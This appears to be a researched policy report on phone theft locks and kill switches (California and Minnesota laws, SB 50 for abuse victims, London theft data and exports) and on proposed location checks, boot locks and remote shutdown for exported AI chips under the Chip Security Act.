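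California's safeguards do not help when an abusive partner controls the phone's account, and they may make things worse. The law does not define "authorized user", but the obvious candidate is the person with the login. That person can reverse the lock or opt out of it, while the partner carrying the phone may be able to do neither. In June 2014, the Assembly business committee's staff wrote that the opt-out was partly for people who did not want the location tracking that came with some locks. A victim of abuse may have the strongest reason to refuse tracking, but cannot do so if the abuser holds the account. Victims are better off if they hold the account and the abuser has only learned the password, because they can change it.

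Gascón's reply about emergency calls was correct, but a person planning to leave an abuser may also need to call a friend, a lawyer or a shelter, and a locked phone might not allow that.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 50* (2025), signed in October 2025, gives victims a way to remove an abuser's access. It covers internet-connected devices in general, and its definition is broad enough to include smartphones. A victim, or someone acting for them, sends a request to the company that manages the account. The request must include:

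- evidence of the abuse, such as a protective order, a police report or a signed statement from a doctor or social worker;
- proof that the victim has exclusive legal possession or control of the device;
- the device's identity and the name of the person to be removed.

SB 50 applies even if the abuser has not been convicted of anything. The company has two business days to end the abuser's access or explain how the victim can reset the device without a password. It may not charge a fee, ask the abuser for approval or tell the abuser that it has removed their access. Unlike the phone law, SB 50 lets an injured person sue, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation for each device.

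The reset option does not work well for phones, because SB 962 requires an enabled lock to survive a hard reset, and a reset that needed no password would help thieves as much as victims. If the theft lock is on, the company will usually have to remove the abuser's access itself. The company, rather than the account holder, would then decide who is entitled to control the phone. The evidence requirements make it hard for a thief to pose as a victim, but the act gives the accused person no procedure for contesting a request before the company carries it out.

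SB 50 will still not cover some victims. It excludes devices that are more than ten years old or that the company no longer supports. The California Business and Professions Code's *§ 22948.35* (2025) exempts companies covered by the federal Safe Connections Act, a 2022 law that helps abuse victims separate their phone lines from shared plans. This exemption mainly affects carriers. The hardest requirement may be proving exclusive possession, especially for someone who still lives with the abuser and uses a phone the abuser bought.

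## Did the feature reduce phone theft?

Theft locks probably reduced iPhone theft in the first years after Apple introduced Activation Lock in September 2013. The case for crediting the Minnesota and California laws is much weaker, because the declines in theft that officials celebrated came before either law applied to any phone. The improvement did not last in London, where police recorded more than 80,000 phone thefts and robberies in 2024, although about nine in ten British iPhone owners had the lock turned on by 2025.

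### The falls came before the laws

London's mayor, Boris Johnson, announced the best-known figures in February 2015 with George Gascón and Eric Schneiderman, who had led the prosecutors' campaign, according to Fortune's *Those ‘kill switches’ on smartphones are working* (2015). Consumer Reports' *Smartphone thefts drop as kill switch usage grows* (2015) compares two national surveys of Americans. *Reducing Mobile Phone Theft and Improving Security* (2014), a study by the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses London police records. The Behavioural Insights Team, a company that began as a British government unit, worked on that study and repeated the analysis with records from 2015.

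| Source | What it counts | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| City officials | iPhones stolen in San Francisco | 12 months from September 2013 | Down 40% |
| City officials | iPhones stolen in New York | 12 months from September 2013 | Down 25% |
| City officials | Smartphones stolen in London | After makers began adding kill switches | Down by half |
| Home Office | iPhones stolen in London | September 2013 to early January 2014 | 3 to 15 a day below trend |
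| Consumer Reports | Americans who had a phone stolen | 2014 against 2013 | Down from 3.1 to 2.1 million |
| Behavioural Insights Team | Phone thefts reported in London | 2015 against 2014 | Down about 20% |

Only the last row extends past July 1, 2015, when the laws began to apply to new phones, and it covers London, which is outside both states. The laws might still have affected London, since makers sell much the same phones everywhere, but by the end of 2015 few Londoners can have owned a phone made in the second half of that year. Gascón himself said in February 2015 that thefts were falling because some manufacturers had already started installing the switches.

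### How much the city figures and surveys can prove

The officials who announced the city figures had campaigned for the laws, and they measured the change from a period when phone theft was unusually high. After an unusually high year, a crime often falls somewhat the next year whatever anybody does about it. The figures also include no comparison with other crimes or with phones that had no lock, so we can't use them to separate the effect of Activation Lock from that of policing or a general fall in crime.

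London's figure is the hardest to credit to the lock alone because it covers all smartphones, and the Home Office found that iPhones made up only a little over half of the phones stolen there. iPhone thefts would have had to fall very steeply to halve the total by themselves. Samsung had added a lock to a few models by then, but owners had to turn it on.

San Francisco's decline later reached 50 percent. Elsewhere, the Wall Street Journal found that phone theft fell 11 percent in Oakland and 17 percent in Austin but rose 32 percent in Seattle. Apple sold the same iPhones in all these cities, so local conditions probably explain much of the difference.

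The Consumer Reports surveys cover the whole country and include thefts that victims never reported to the police. They suggest that thefts fell by about a third in a year. Consumer Reports warned, however, that it used slightly different methods in the two surveys, which could account for some of the drop.

The figures for lost phones strengthen this warning. An article quoted by Farrell gives the earlier survey's estimate that Americans lost 1.4 million smartphones in 2013. The next survey put losses for 2014 at 3.1 million. Estimated thefts fell by 1 million, but estimated losses rose by 1.7 million, so the total number of missing phones rose from 4.5 million to 5.2 million. Someone whose phone disappears from a bar table may not know whether it was stolen, so a small change in the survey questions could have moved many phones from one category to the other. Even the lower estimate for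 thefts was above the 1.6 million that Consumer Reports had estimated for 2012.

### The strongest early evidence

The London analysis is more convincing because it compares iPhones with other phones. It uses police records from August 1, 2012, to January 5, 2014, about three and a half months after Apple released iOS 7 with Activation Lock.

Using a method called regression discontinuity, the analysts estimated the trend in daily iPhone thefts before the release and looked for a break afterwards. Thefts first rose slightly because Apple had launched the iPhone 5S and 5C at the same time, and thefts usually rise when a new phone comes out. They then fell, and by the end of the period there were between 3 and 15 fewer a day than the trend predicted. The result was statistically significant at the 95 percent level, and the Behavioural Insights Team found no similar pattern for any other phone.

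This effect is modest. People reported almost 100,000 stolen phones to London police in 2013, or about 270 a day. If half were iPhones, a reduction of 3 to 15 a day is 2 to 11 percent of iPhone thefts. But the lock was new, owners still had to turn it on, and many thieves may not have heard of it. The Home Office expected a larger effect once the lock was widely known.

Comparing iPhones with other phones helps rule out rival explanations. A general fall in crime or a seasonal drop should have affected Samsung phones too. Crime had been falling for years, with domestic burglaries in England and Wales down from an estimated 2.4 million in 1995 to 0.8 million in the 2014/15 survey, according to Britain's statistics office, the ONS. The Behavioural Insights Team later found that reported phone thefts in London drop sharply at Christmas, which is when the first study's data ended. A seasonal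 drop confined to iPhones is possible but unlikely.

Policing is also unlikely to explain why only iPhone thefts fell. London police had started Operation Ringtone in February 2013, adding patrols where phone theft was common and working with secondhand dealers to identify stolen handsets. These measures applied to all brands.

Factors other than Activation Lock may explain more of the national trend. Recorded thefts from the person, mostly pickpocketing and snatching, fell in England and Wales in 2013 after rising for two years. Activation Lock arrived with iOS 7, which was available for only the last three and a half months of that year, so it can explain little of the fall. The Home Office said only that police work and better security had coincided with the decline.

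Police intelligence suggests that the lock worked by denying thieves a profit. Officers reported that the black market price of some stolen iPhones fell after iOS 7. If patrols alone had reduced theft, a fall in prices would have been less likely, since scarcer stolen phones would normally cost more.

### Did thieves turn to other phones?

A lock on one brand may simply lead thieves to steal another. Comparing raw numbers does not answer the question, because thieves will take more of whichever phone is most common. The Home Office therefore calculated a theft ratio:

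theft ratio = a model's share of targeted thefts ÷ its share of untargeted thefts

In a targeted theft, such as a snatch from someone's hand, the thief can see the phone. In an untargeted theft, the thief takes a handbag or burgles a home without knowing which phone is inside. Suppose a model makes up 15 percent of snatched phones but 10 percent of those in stolen handbags. Dividing the first share by the second gives a ratio of 1.5, which means that thieves choose the model 50 percent more often than they would by chance. The analysts used untargeted thefts to estimate how many people carried each model because the phone companies would not share their figures.

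In the first ratio, which covers August 2012 to January 2014, the iPhone 5 ranked highest by a wide margin, followed by the 5C, 5S and 4S. The 5C and 5S shipped with iOS 7, so having Activation Lock available did not make them unattractive to thieves in their first months on sale.

The Home Office's *Reducing mobile phone theft and improving security* (2016) included the second ratio, based on thefts from 2015, alongside national survey data. The most targeted phone was now the HTC M8, which ran Android, and Apple and Samsung models took second to eighth place. The Behavioural Insights Team concluded that thieves were targeting a wider variety of phones, even though reported thefts had fallen overall.

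This looks like displacement from Apple to other brands, but a ratio based on shares would change in the same direction if iPhone thefts fell and other thefts stayed the same. If thieves steal 100 iPhones and 50 Samsungs one month and 75 iPhones and 50 Samsungs the next, Samsung's share rises from 33 to 40 percent.

A finding by Ruda and colleagues has the same problem. Thieves in London had been stealing about twice as many Apple phones as Samsung phones, but in the 100 days after iOS 7 they stole only about one and a half times as many. If Samsung thefts stayed constant, iPhone thefts fell by about a quarter, much more than the 2 to 11 percent implied by the Home Office's estimate. Either iPhone thefts were already falling before Apple introduced the lock, or thieves were stealing more Samsungs.

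Some displacement may well have happened, but it was not complete, since the total fell by about a fifth between 2014 and 2015. Farrell had argued that displacement was a weak objection to crime prevention in general, citing a review that found good measures usually move little crime elsewhere and often reduce crime they were not aimed at.

The Behavioural Insights Team also reported that phone thefts had fallen among both sexes and all ages except men aged 22 to 24. Women aged 18 to 21 remained the most likely victims.

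Over a longer period, iPhones did not become safer from theft than other phones. They made up more than half of the phones stolen in London in 2012 and 2013, and about 80 percent of those reported stolen in 2024. iPhones are expensive, and their owners may be more likely to report a theft, as both the police and Apple suggested to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. Still, the lock had not led London's thieves to prefer other phones, even though nearly every iPhone owner used it.

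### What the laws may have added

Apple showed its lock to prosecutors before their coalition launched, so neither law can have caused Apple to develop it. Public pressure may have contributed. Gary Davis, an Apple executive, told the committee in June 2025 that Apple introduced Activation Lock in response to public concern very similar to the concern that led to the hearing.

The laws are more likely to have mattered for Android phones. In June 2015, three weeks before the California and Minnesota requirements began, Consumer Reports wrote that Android phones in general still lacked the technology. Manufacturers had not adopted Google's first version, released in late 2014, presumably because of performance problems. A legal deadline gave them a reason to adopt the next one. But Google had announced its plans in June 2014, before California passed its law, and the industry had promised to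 provide such tools anyway.

Measuring what the laws added would be hard even with better theft data. A researcher would normally compare states with and without a mandate. But makers put the same locks on phones sold in both, so a successful law would also have reduced theft in states without a mandate. Comparing phones made just before and just after July 1, 2015, would not work either, because a thief on the street cannot tell them apart.

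Dion Price, the chief executive of Trustonic, told the committee that a California mandate had reduced phone theft by about half, but that the effect gradually "petered out". Trustonic sells phone-locking services to carriers and retailers, and Price was arguing for a central system much like the one the company runs. He gave no data, and he dated the mandate to six or seven years before the hearing, though it had applied for almost ten. His figure matches San Francisco's later decline, but much of that decline came before the law took effect.

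### Farrell's prediction

While the American bills were still pending, Farrell predicted that if owners could reverse kill switches, the switches would probably meet the same limits as blacklists: incomplete coverage, reprogramming by thieves, careless dealers and exports. He thought kill switches might have better coverage because owners would trigger them, but he worried that thieves might learn to reverse them too.

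He was right about coverage, at least for Apple. Davis told the committee that 91 percent of UK users had Activation Lock in place. A few national blacklists covered a similar share of phone subscribers, but they could block only phones that owners had reported stolen.

Farrell was also partly right that thieves would undo the lock, though many now do it by deceiving the owner rather than changing the phone's software. The Metropolitan Police's *Met seizes hundreds of stolen phones as thefts hit four-year low* (2026) describes criminals contacting victims on their other devices to get passwords, either by posing as trusted organizations or by making threats. These methods work because the owner's password can reverse the lock. Thieves did get through the software on Android phones, and Simon Wingrove, a Google engineer, acknowledged to the committee that people were still reusing stolen phones.

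Dealers were less of a weakness than Farrell feared. He criticized a Canadian company that bought used phones by mail, paying more than $200 for many smartphones, apparently without checking that the sellers owned them. The company required sellers of Apple devices to turn off Find My iPhone first, so a thief who couldn't remove Activation Lock could not sell the phone there. Farrell objected to this requirement because he thought it made stolen phones harder to identify.

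Exports followed his prediction most closely, and they became the center of the British debate.

### Phone theft returns to London

In June 2025, the Metropolitan Police told the committee that people had reported about 80,000 stolen smartphones in London in 2024, up from 64,000 in 2023. The 2024 total was still below 2013's almost 100,000 phones, although the counts may not be exactly comparable.

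| Year | Phones or offences recorded by London police |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Almost 100,000 phones |
| 2023 | 64,000 phones |
| 2024 | 81,439 offences |
| 2025 | 71,867 offences |
| January to August 2026 | 39,793 offences |

Thefts on this scale show that the lock had not made phone theft unprofitable, though there might have been more thefts without it. Police put the street value of the phones stolen in 2024 at around £20 million, and the cost of replacing them at around £50 million. About half of London's robberies involved phones, the same share that San Francisco's prosecutors had cited more than a decade earlier when arguing for a kill switch.

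The trade had also become more organized. Commander James Conway, who led the police work on phone theft, described teenagers on stolen bikes taking 10 or 20 phones in one outing and passing them to a handler, who had others carry them abroad. Gangs that had dealt mainly in drugs had moved into phones. The National's *Apple global security change ‘protects phones from being stolen’* (2026) reported advertisements on Snapchat offering children up to £380 for a stolen iPhone, with a £100 bonus for stealing ten.

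Katarina Zotovic, an analyst at the security firm S-RM, suggested that if stolen phones lose only part of their value, a gang that wants a certain income may steal more of them. To make £3,000, for example, it needs 10 phones at £300 each but 30 at £100. Zotovic therefore thought a stolen phone should lose all its value. But a gang can steal more phones only if it finds enough thieves willing to take the same risk for a third of the money, and the fall in both prices and thefts after iOS 7 suggests that it can't always do so.

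### Reused abroad or broken up for parts?

London police estimated that about 75 percent of stolen phones left the country, based on the sample of about 4,000 IMEI numbers they had given to Apple and Google. Algeria and China, including Hong Kong, each accounted for about 28 percent of the phones. One smuggling network may have sent up to 40,000 phones to China in 2024 and 2025, about 40 percent of those stolen in London during that time. Three of its handlers pleaded guilty in April 2026, The National reported.

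As Farrell described, exporting a phone gets around a blacklist. Darren Scates, the police force's technology chief, said the shared international list reached only about 10 percent of the world's network operators, with poor coverage in Africa, the Middle East and much of the Far East. Phones from London were also worth more in China because they lacked the government restrictions on phones sold there. But Activation Lock works the same way in every country, so exporting a locked iPhone makes sense only if somebody abroad can unlock it or will pay for its parts.

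Police and phone makers disagreed about whether stolen phones were more often used again or sold for parts. Conway said about three-quarters of the exported phones in the sample had reconnected and were in use overseas. The phone companies argued in written evidence that thieves mainly sold phones for parts. LBC's Jacob Paul reported that in October 2025 the committee's members, citing police figures, told the Home Secretary they doubted the companies' claim.

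The police account is hard to reconcile with the number of locked phones. Of every 100 phones stolen in London, about 80 were iPhones. If 91 percent of those had the lock on, the same share as among UK users generally, about 7 had it off. Even if none of the other 20 phones had a working lock, only about 27 were easy to reuse. But if 75 of the 100 went abroad and three-quarters of those came back into use, about 56 were reused.

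Criminals may have opened the other 29 by tricking owners or watching them type their passcodes. The count of phones in use may also be too high. An iPhone contacts Apple's servers when someone tries to set it up, even if the lock then stops it from working, so a locked phone that a dealer in Shenzhen switched on once before taking it apart could appear in the data as reconnected. Scates told the committee that Apple and Google were still working out how many phones were in use and how many had been taken apart.

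Price estimated that only 7 to 9 percent of stolen phones worldwide are broken up for parts. He had a commercial reason to emphasize the reuse of whole phones, since his company's locks cannot prevent the sale of parts. Apple had the opposite incentive, because a large trade in parts would suggest that Activation Lock was keeping whole phones out of use. Davis said Apple had seen significant reuse of parts it believed were stolen, and promised to send the committee its evidence.

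A phone can be worth stealing for its parts even if nobody ever unlocks it. A screen for an expensive iPhone can sell for several hundred dollars. Apple responded in 2024 with iOS 18, which extended Activation Lock to some components by linking their serial numbers to the owner's account. As Zotovic understood it, a linked part still worked in another phone, but less well, so it lost only some of its value. Farrell's table of problems does not include parts, and a permanent kill switch would not have stopped the trade in them.

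### Why police wanted another block

London police had been asking Apple and Google since October 2023 to block phones reported stolen from their online services. The owner's password alone could not undo such a block, so tricking the owner would no longer be enough to make the phone usable. The block would not stop thieves from selling the phone for parts.

The companies worried about false reports, so police asked the carrier Vodafone whether people abused Britain's existing network blacklist. Vodafone said it saw no significant abuse, and Scates pointed out that a company could always unblock a phone. Vodafone's experience is useful evidence, but blocking someone's Apple or Google services would do more harm than cutting off a phone line. Davis said more than 1,000 people a month already tried to impersonate Apple's customers.

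Zotovic and Price, who both supported stronger locks, did not think the block would solve the problem. Zotovic called it a second layer of protection and did not expect it to reduce theft dramatically. Price warned that there were ways around it and wanted a lock built into the phone's chip instead.

Members of Parliament suspected a financial motive, much as Gascón had suspected the American carriers. Kit Malthouse, a former policing minister, told Davis that stopping theft would cost the industry about £50 million a year in replacement sales in London, and that Apple also earned money from the people who later used the stolen phones. Farrell had described the replacement-sales incentive in 2015. Davis rejected the accusation and said Apple had invested many hundreds of millions in protections. The accusation is economically plausible, but the committee had no direct evidence of Apple's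 motives, and Apple also had reasons to prevent theft, since it advertises its phones as secure. Google replied to the committee's October letter that it had invested in advanced theft protection, the BBC reported.

In March 2026, police also asked for antitheft features to be on by default and for easier access to IMEI numbers, so officers could return phones to their owners. The second request resembles Farrell's suggestion from a decade earlier that phones should display an identifying number like a license plate. Sir Mark Rowley, the head of the Metropolitan Police, threatened to seek a law if the companies did not act. Apple agreed in June to share data, but Rowley still wanted a law, partly to make every phone company publish figures on stolen phones and reconnections. Those figures could settle the dispute over parts.

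Police cited a survey of 1,109 adults in which 83 percent supported permanently blocking stolen phones. But the block Scates had described to the committee was reversible. The survey does not show how many people would support a block if told that a false report might disable their own phone.

### Why thefts fell again in 2025 and 2026

Phone thefts and robberies in London fell by about 12 percent in 2025. In the first eight months of 2026 they were 19 percent lower than a year earlier. The Metropolitan Police credited their own operations and, more recently, Apple's security changes.

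The timing and geography of the decline suggest that policing was the main cause. Thefts were already falling in early 2025, more than a year before Apple and the police announced their agreement. By June 2026, offences were down 45.8 percent in Westminster, where police had concentrated much of their effort, compared with about 20 percent across London. A change to iPhone software would apply equally throughout the city.

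Thefts did not fall faster after the June announcement either. The National reported that offences in the first five months of 2026 were down by 6,700, or 20.6 percent. Subtracting those months from the police figures for January to August implies a fall of about 16 percent in June, July and August. This doesn't prove that Apple's change failed, because thieves and buyers may need time to notice that more phones are unusable, as they probably did in 2013.

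IBTimes UK's *Apple Kill Switch Makes Stolen iPhones Unsellable Worldwide* (2026) reported that Apple's change had cut reactivations of stolen phones by 60 percent. The police announcement of the agreement included no such number, so the figure is weak evidence.

In October 2026 the Metropolitan Police said phone theft was at a four-year low, based on a comparison of Augusts. There were 3,963 offences in August 2026, the fewest in any August since 2022. That was still about 20 percent more than the 3,311 in August 2022, even after more than a year of intensive policing.

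## What controls have been proposed for AI chips?

US lawmakers believe that advanced AI chips reach China through intermediaries, much as London's stolen phones reach foreign buyers through handlers and smugglers. In the cases that worry Congress, the intermediary, often in Southeast Asia, buys the chips rather than stealing them, then passes them to a Chinese customer that US rules bar from buying them directly. The control closest to becoming law would only help officials find such chips. More drastic proposals would slow the chips down or stop them from working.

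### Why lawmakers want to follow chips abroad

AI chips are the processors that companies install by the thousand in data centers to train and run AI systems. Nvidia designs most of them. Presidents Biden and Trump both tightened the limits on selling them to China, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and former physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters he feared that the Chinese military would use smuggled chips to design weapons.

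Estimates of chip smuggling are rough. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's defense of the bill, estimates that 140,000 chips worth $5 billion to $7 billion were smuggled to China in 2024. Nobody seriously disputes that smuggling happens. On December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules.

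The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, enforces those rules. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that BIS could not tell which exported chips deserved an investigation. Location checks would at least separate the chips that were probably in the right place from the rest.

Finding the chips would solve only part of the problem. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, also complained that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. A chip that a Chinese company rents over the internet stays in its approved data center, so a location check would not detect this use.

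### Four designs

Proposed controls on exported chips differ in what they do to the chip and who could use them, though critics often call any such control a kill switch.

| Design | What happens to the chip | Who would hold the control | Who has proposed it | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | It keeps working, and somebody learns roughly where it is | The owner or maker runs the check, and the Commerce Department can ask for the results | The sponsors of the Chip Security Act | Yes, in limited use |
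| Boot lock | It does not start without a valid license | Whoever issues the licenses, under government rules | Foster, in May 2025 and again in November 2026 | Not when Foster first proposed it |
| Reduced performance | It runs more slowly | Whoever controls the chip's built-in software | No bill would require it, but a 2025 bill called for a study that would have covered it | On some gaming cards, for another purpose |
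| Remote shutdown | It stops when it receives a command | Whoever can send a command the chip accepts | No bill would require it, but the same study could have covered it | Nvidia denies that its chips have it |

### Reporting a chip's location

The usual proposal relies on timing a signal, called a ping, between the chip and a trusted server in a known place:

1. The server sends the chip a random number.
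2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. The signature shows that the reply came from that chip and not from another computer.
3. The server measures how long the exchange took.
4. Because no signal can travel faster than light, the time sets a limit on how far away the chip can be.

Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so the limit is:

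maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a reply arrives over fiber 10 milliseconds after a server sends its request, it must have come from within 1,000 kilometers. A chip in Shanghai, roughly 3,800 kilometers from Singapore, would need at least 38 milliseconds to answer a server there, so it could not pass for a chip in a Singapore data center. Delaying the reply would only make the chip seem farther away. A smuggler would do better to extract the chip's secret key and use it to answer from an ordinary computer in the approved location, so the scheme depends on how well the chip protects that key.

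Supporters disagree about its precision. The Action Fund promises a location accurate to about 50 miles, while Fist expected it to identify only the country. By the formula, a single server can place a chip within 50 miles (80 kilometers) only if the reply takes less than 0.8 milliseconds, which requires a server close to every data center. Fist's estimate is more realistic for a worldwide scheme, and export rules usually depend on the country.

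The check leaves the chip running, even if the chip has moved. If a chip never replies, investigators also have a reason to look for it. An honest customer whose network fails would face questions but could still use the chip.

The Action Fund says companies would collect the location data and notify the government only when they have credible evidence of smuggling or tampering. But both the 2025 Senate bill and a 2026 House version would let the Commerce Department verify a chip's location itself and keep a record of every covered chip's location and current user. The department might not use these powers, but the group's claim that the act "does not permit government surveillance" is overstated.

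The technology already exists. Two people with direct knowledge of Google's operations told Reuters that the company tracks its own AI chips across its data centers for security. The Action Fund also points to working prototypes on Nvidia's H100 chips.

### Refusing to start without a license

With a boot lock, a chip's built-in software checks at startup for a license, a small digital file signed by its issuer. If the license is missing, has expired or belongs to another chip, the chip doesn't start. This resembles the activation check on an erased iPhone, except that permission comes from a license issuer instead of the owner's password.

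Foster proposed a two-part plan to Reuters on May 5, 2025. US regulators would write rules for tracking chips and separate rules to stop chips from starting unless they were properly licensed under export controls. Reuters reported that stopping chips from starting would be technically harder than tracking them. Foster still wanted to ask chipmakers, "How would you actually implement this?"

The Chip Security Act does not include the boot lock. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Senate bill on May 8, and Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the House version a week later with Foster as a co-leader. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) describes the House bill as requiring technology to verify a chip's location. The boot lock was Foster's idea, and he hasn't given it up. In November 2026 he told MIT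 Technology Review that he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year. It would require licenses to operate advanced GPUs (graphics processing units, the kind of chip Nvidia sells), and somebody would have to verify the license before the chip could connect.

A permanent license would do little to stop an intermediary from buying a licensed chip and reselling it, because the license would travel with the chip. To stop resale, the license would have to expire regularly or work only in one place. But if licenses expire, the issuer can disable any customer's chips by refusing to renew the license, even if the customer has done nothing wrong. A boot lock strong enough to stop smuggling would therefore give its issuer much of the power of a kill switch.

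### Slowing a chip down

A chip could also respond to a missing license or a wrong location by running slowly. Its built-in software might lower its speed or limit how fast it exchanges data with other chips, making it much less useful for training large AI systems. Slowing a chip by mistake would do less harm than stopping it from starting, but an honest customer would find the problem harder to notice. A slowed chip would also still be worth something to a smuggler.

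Senator Cotton's original Senate bill, the *Chip Security Act* (2025), would require the Commerce Department to study ways "to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. That phrase covers slowing a chip down and is broad enough to cover shutting it off.

Nvidia announced a similar control for a different reason in February 2021. Its new gaming card, the GeForce RTX 3060, would detect when it was being used to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum and cut the mining speed by about half. The following month Nvidia accidentally released software that removed the limit on some cards. So a chipmaker can slow a product for a particular use, but keeping the limit in place is harder, even when hobbyists rather than governments are trying to remove it.

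### Shutting a chip off remotely, and China's reaction

Remote shutdown means that a chip stops working when it receives a command. Only this one of the four designs is a kill switch in the strict sense. Whoever could send a valid command could disable the chip, whether that was the owner, the maker or a government agency. As with a stolen phone, the command works only if it arrives. Some data centers are "air-gapped", meaning they have no connection to outside networks, and a smuggler would have a strong reason to run one. For remote shutdown to work there, the chip would have to shut itself off after a period without contact, much like a chip with an expiring license.

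No version of the Chip Security Act has required remote shutdown, but the idea soon caused trouble for Nvidia in China. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned the company to explain possible "backdoors" (hidden ways into a system) in the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia designed for China to meet US export limits. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking and said US experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature.

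Nvidia answered that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. It later said, "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware," and rejected any comparison with optional smartphone software.

The regulator's announcement gave no technical evidence that the H20 could be shut down remotely, and China had its own reasons to push companies toward Chinese chips. But the regulator's suspicion about what US lawmakers might want later had some basis, since Cotton's bill called for a study of ways to change how smuggled chips work. Nvidia had to defend itself to the Chinese government over a feature that no US law required and that the company said it had never built.

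### How the Chip Security Act changed

On June 28, 2026, Huizenga offered a much longer version of the act as an amendment to the House's annual defense bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) gives companies more ways to comply than Cotton's original does, and gives the government more time.

| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 |
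|---|---|---|
| First requirement | Chips must have location verification before export | Chips must have some way of showing whether anyone has illegally diverted them |
| Deadline | 180 days after the act becomes law | One year |
| Accepted methods | Software, hardware or physical measures that verify location | Site audits, company attestations, pings or other methods the Commerce Department accepts |
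| Reports to the government | Export license holders must report credible signs of diversion or tampering | The department may require a report when a check fails |
| Later study | Includes monitoring what chips compute and changing how smuggled chips work | Drops both, but includes any other suitable way to prevent unauthorized use |
| Later requirements | The department must impose additional measures it finds appropriate | The department may impose them |
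| Kill switches | Not mentioned | The act does not direct the department to require them |
| Waiver | None | Allowed if the rules harm US competitiveness and meet other conditions |

The 2026 text covers chips for data centers, and only after export. It does not direct the department to require physical changes to chips for the location checks. The department would first study which methods work and what they cost, and report to Congress within 210 days. It would then propose rules within 270 days and finish them within a year. The requirement would apply only as far as it matched the recommendations in the department's report, so cautious recommendations could produce a weak rule.

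Location tracking is therefore optional under this version. A company might comply by letting auditors count its chips, or by having a trusted US company attest that none are missing. These alternatives help air-gapped data centers, which cannot answer pings. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the act, said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged," but this version does not require that.

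Chip owners can also evade audits if they know when to expect them. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, pointed out that the bill calls only for "periodic" audits, so an owner could move chips in or out before the auditors arrived. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal experience, was reading a version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, but the June text has the same wording. That wording doesn't prohibit surprise inspections, so the Commerce Department could fix the problem by requiring them in its rules.

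Under both versions of the act, the department would also consider whether the United States could relax its export limits for chips with the new protections. The Action Fund argues that officials who can check where chips are will have less reason to block sales to whole regions with a smuggling problem.

### Does the act forbid kill switches?

The 2026 text provides that nothing in it "may be construed to direct the Secretary" of Commerce to require a mechanism that might hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism." Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside an approved area. The clause also seems to cover boot locks and deliberate slowdowns, because both hinder a chip's functionality.

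Under this clause, nobody may read the act as requiring kill switches, but that doesn't prohibit them. The Action Fund quotes the clause as proof that the act "explicitly forbids" kill switches, though it also explains the clause more accurately. A ban would bar the Secretary from requiring a kill switch, or bar companies from exporting chips with one.

Within two years of the act becoming law, and then every year for three more years, the department would assess "enhanced" mechanisms. Each assessment would have to cover ways to prevent tampering and any other method the Secretary considers appropriate for preventing unauthorized use. A boot lock would fit that description. Within two years of each assessment, the department could require the mechanisms it found appropriate. If the act became law in December 2026, the first of these requirements could come as late as December 2030.

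If a future Secretary wanted to require a boot lock in that second stage, chipmakers would argue that Congress had named kill switches because it did not want them. The Secretary could reply that the clause means only that the act does not *direct* the department to impose one, which leaves the department free to choose. Another clause preserves the department's older powers over exports, which might give the Secretary a separate legal basis. A court could side with the chipmakers, but the wording does not guarantee that.

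The clause also applies only to the government, so Nvidia could voluntarily build a kill switch into its chips without violating the act.

Supporters have a stronger case about the first stage, because audits, attestations and pings would all leave a chip running normally. The 2026 version is also much less like a kill switch than the original, because it drops the study of changing how smuggled chips work and no longer requires the department to impose later measures.

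### Where the act stands

As of December 5, 2026, the Chip Security Act was close to becoming law. Scott endorsed it and two other chip bills on December 3, shortly before questioning Huang. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico's report that this was the first time he had signaled support for them.

House and Senate leaders had already agreed, and Scott's approval was the last the bills needed to be included in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, according to Faisal (2026), who relays Bloomberg's reporting in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Faisal expected the text within days and describes the Chip Security Act's part of it as a choice between "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which is consistent with the June version. But negotiators may have changed the details, including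 the kill switch clause.

Of the other two bills, the AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line for at least 18 months and would address remote use of chips in foreign data centers. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips.

Congress has passed a defense authorization bill every year for more than half a century, so attaching the act to it greatly improves the act's chances of passing but doesn't guarantee it. In 2025, Nvidia successfully lobbied, with White House support, to remove another chip measure, the Gain AI Act, from the defense bill.

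### Is location checking feasible?

The chip industry's main public objection is that the technology isn't ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the act and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." In a letter that the Action Fund answers, technology and semiconductor trade groups wanted the technology "validated at a global deployment scale" before any mandate and noted that air-gapped data centers could not use it. Another group, the Information Technology Industry Council, worried that tracking would make US chipmakers less competitive.

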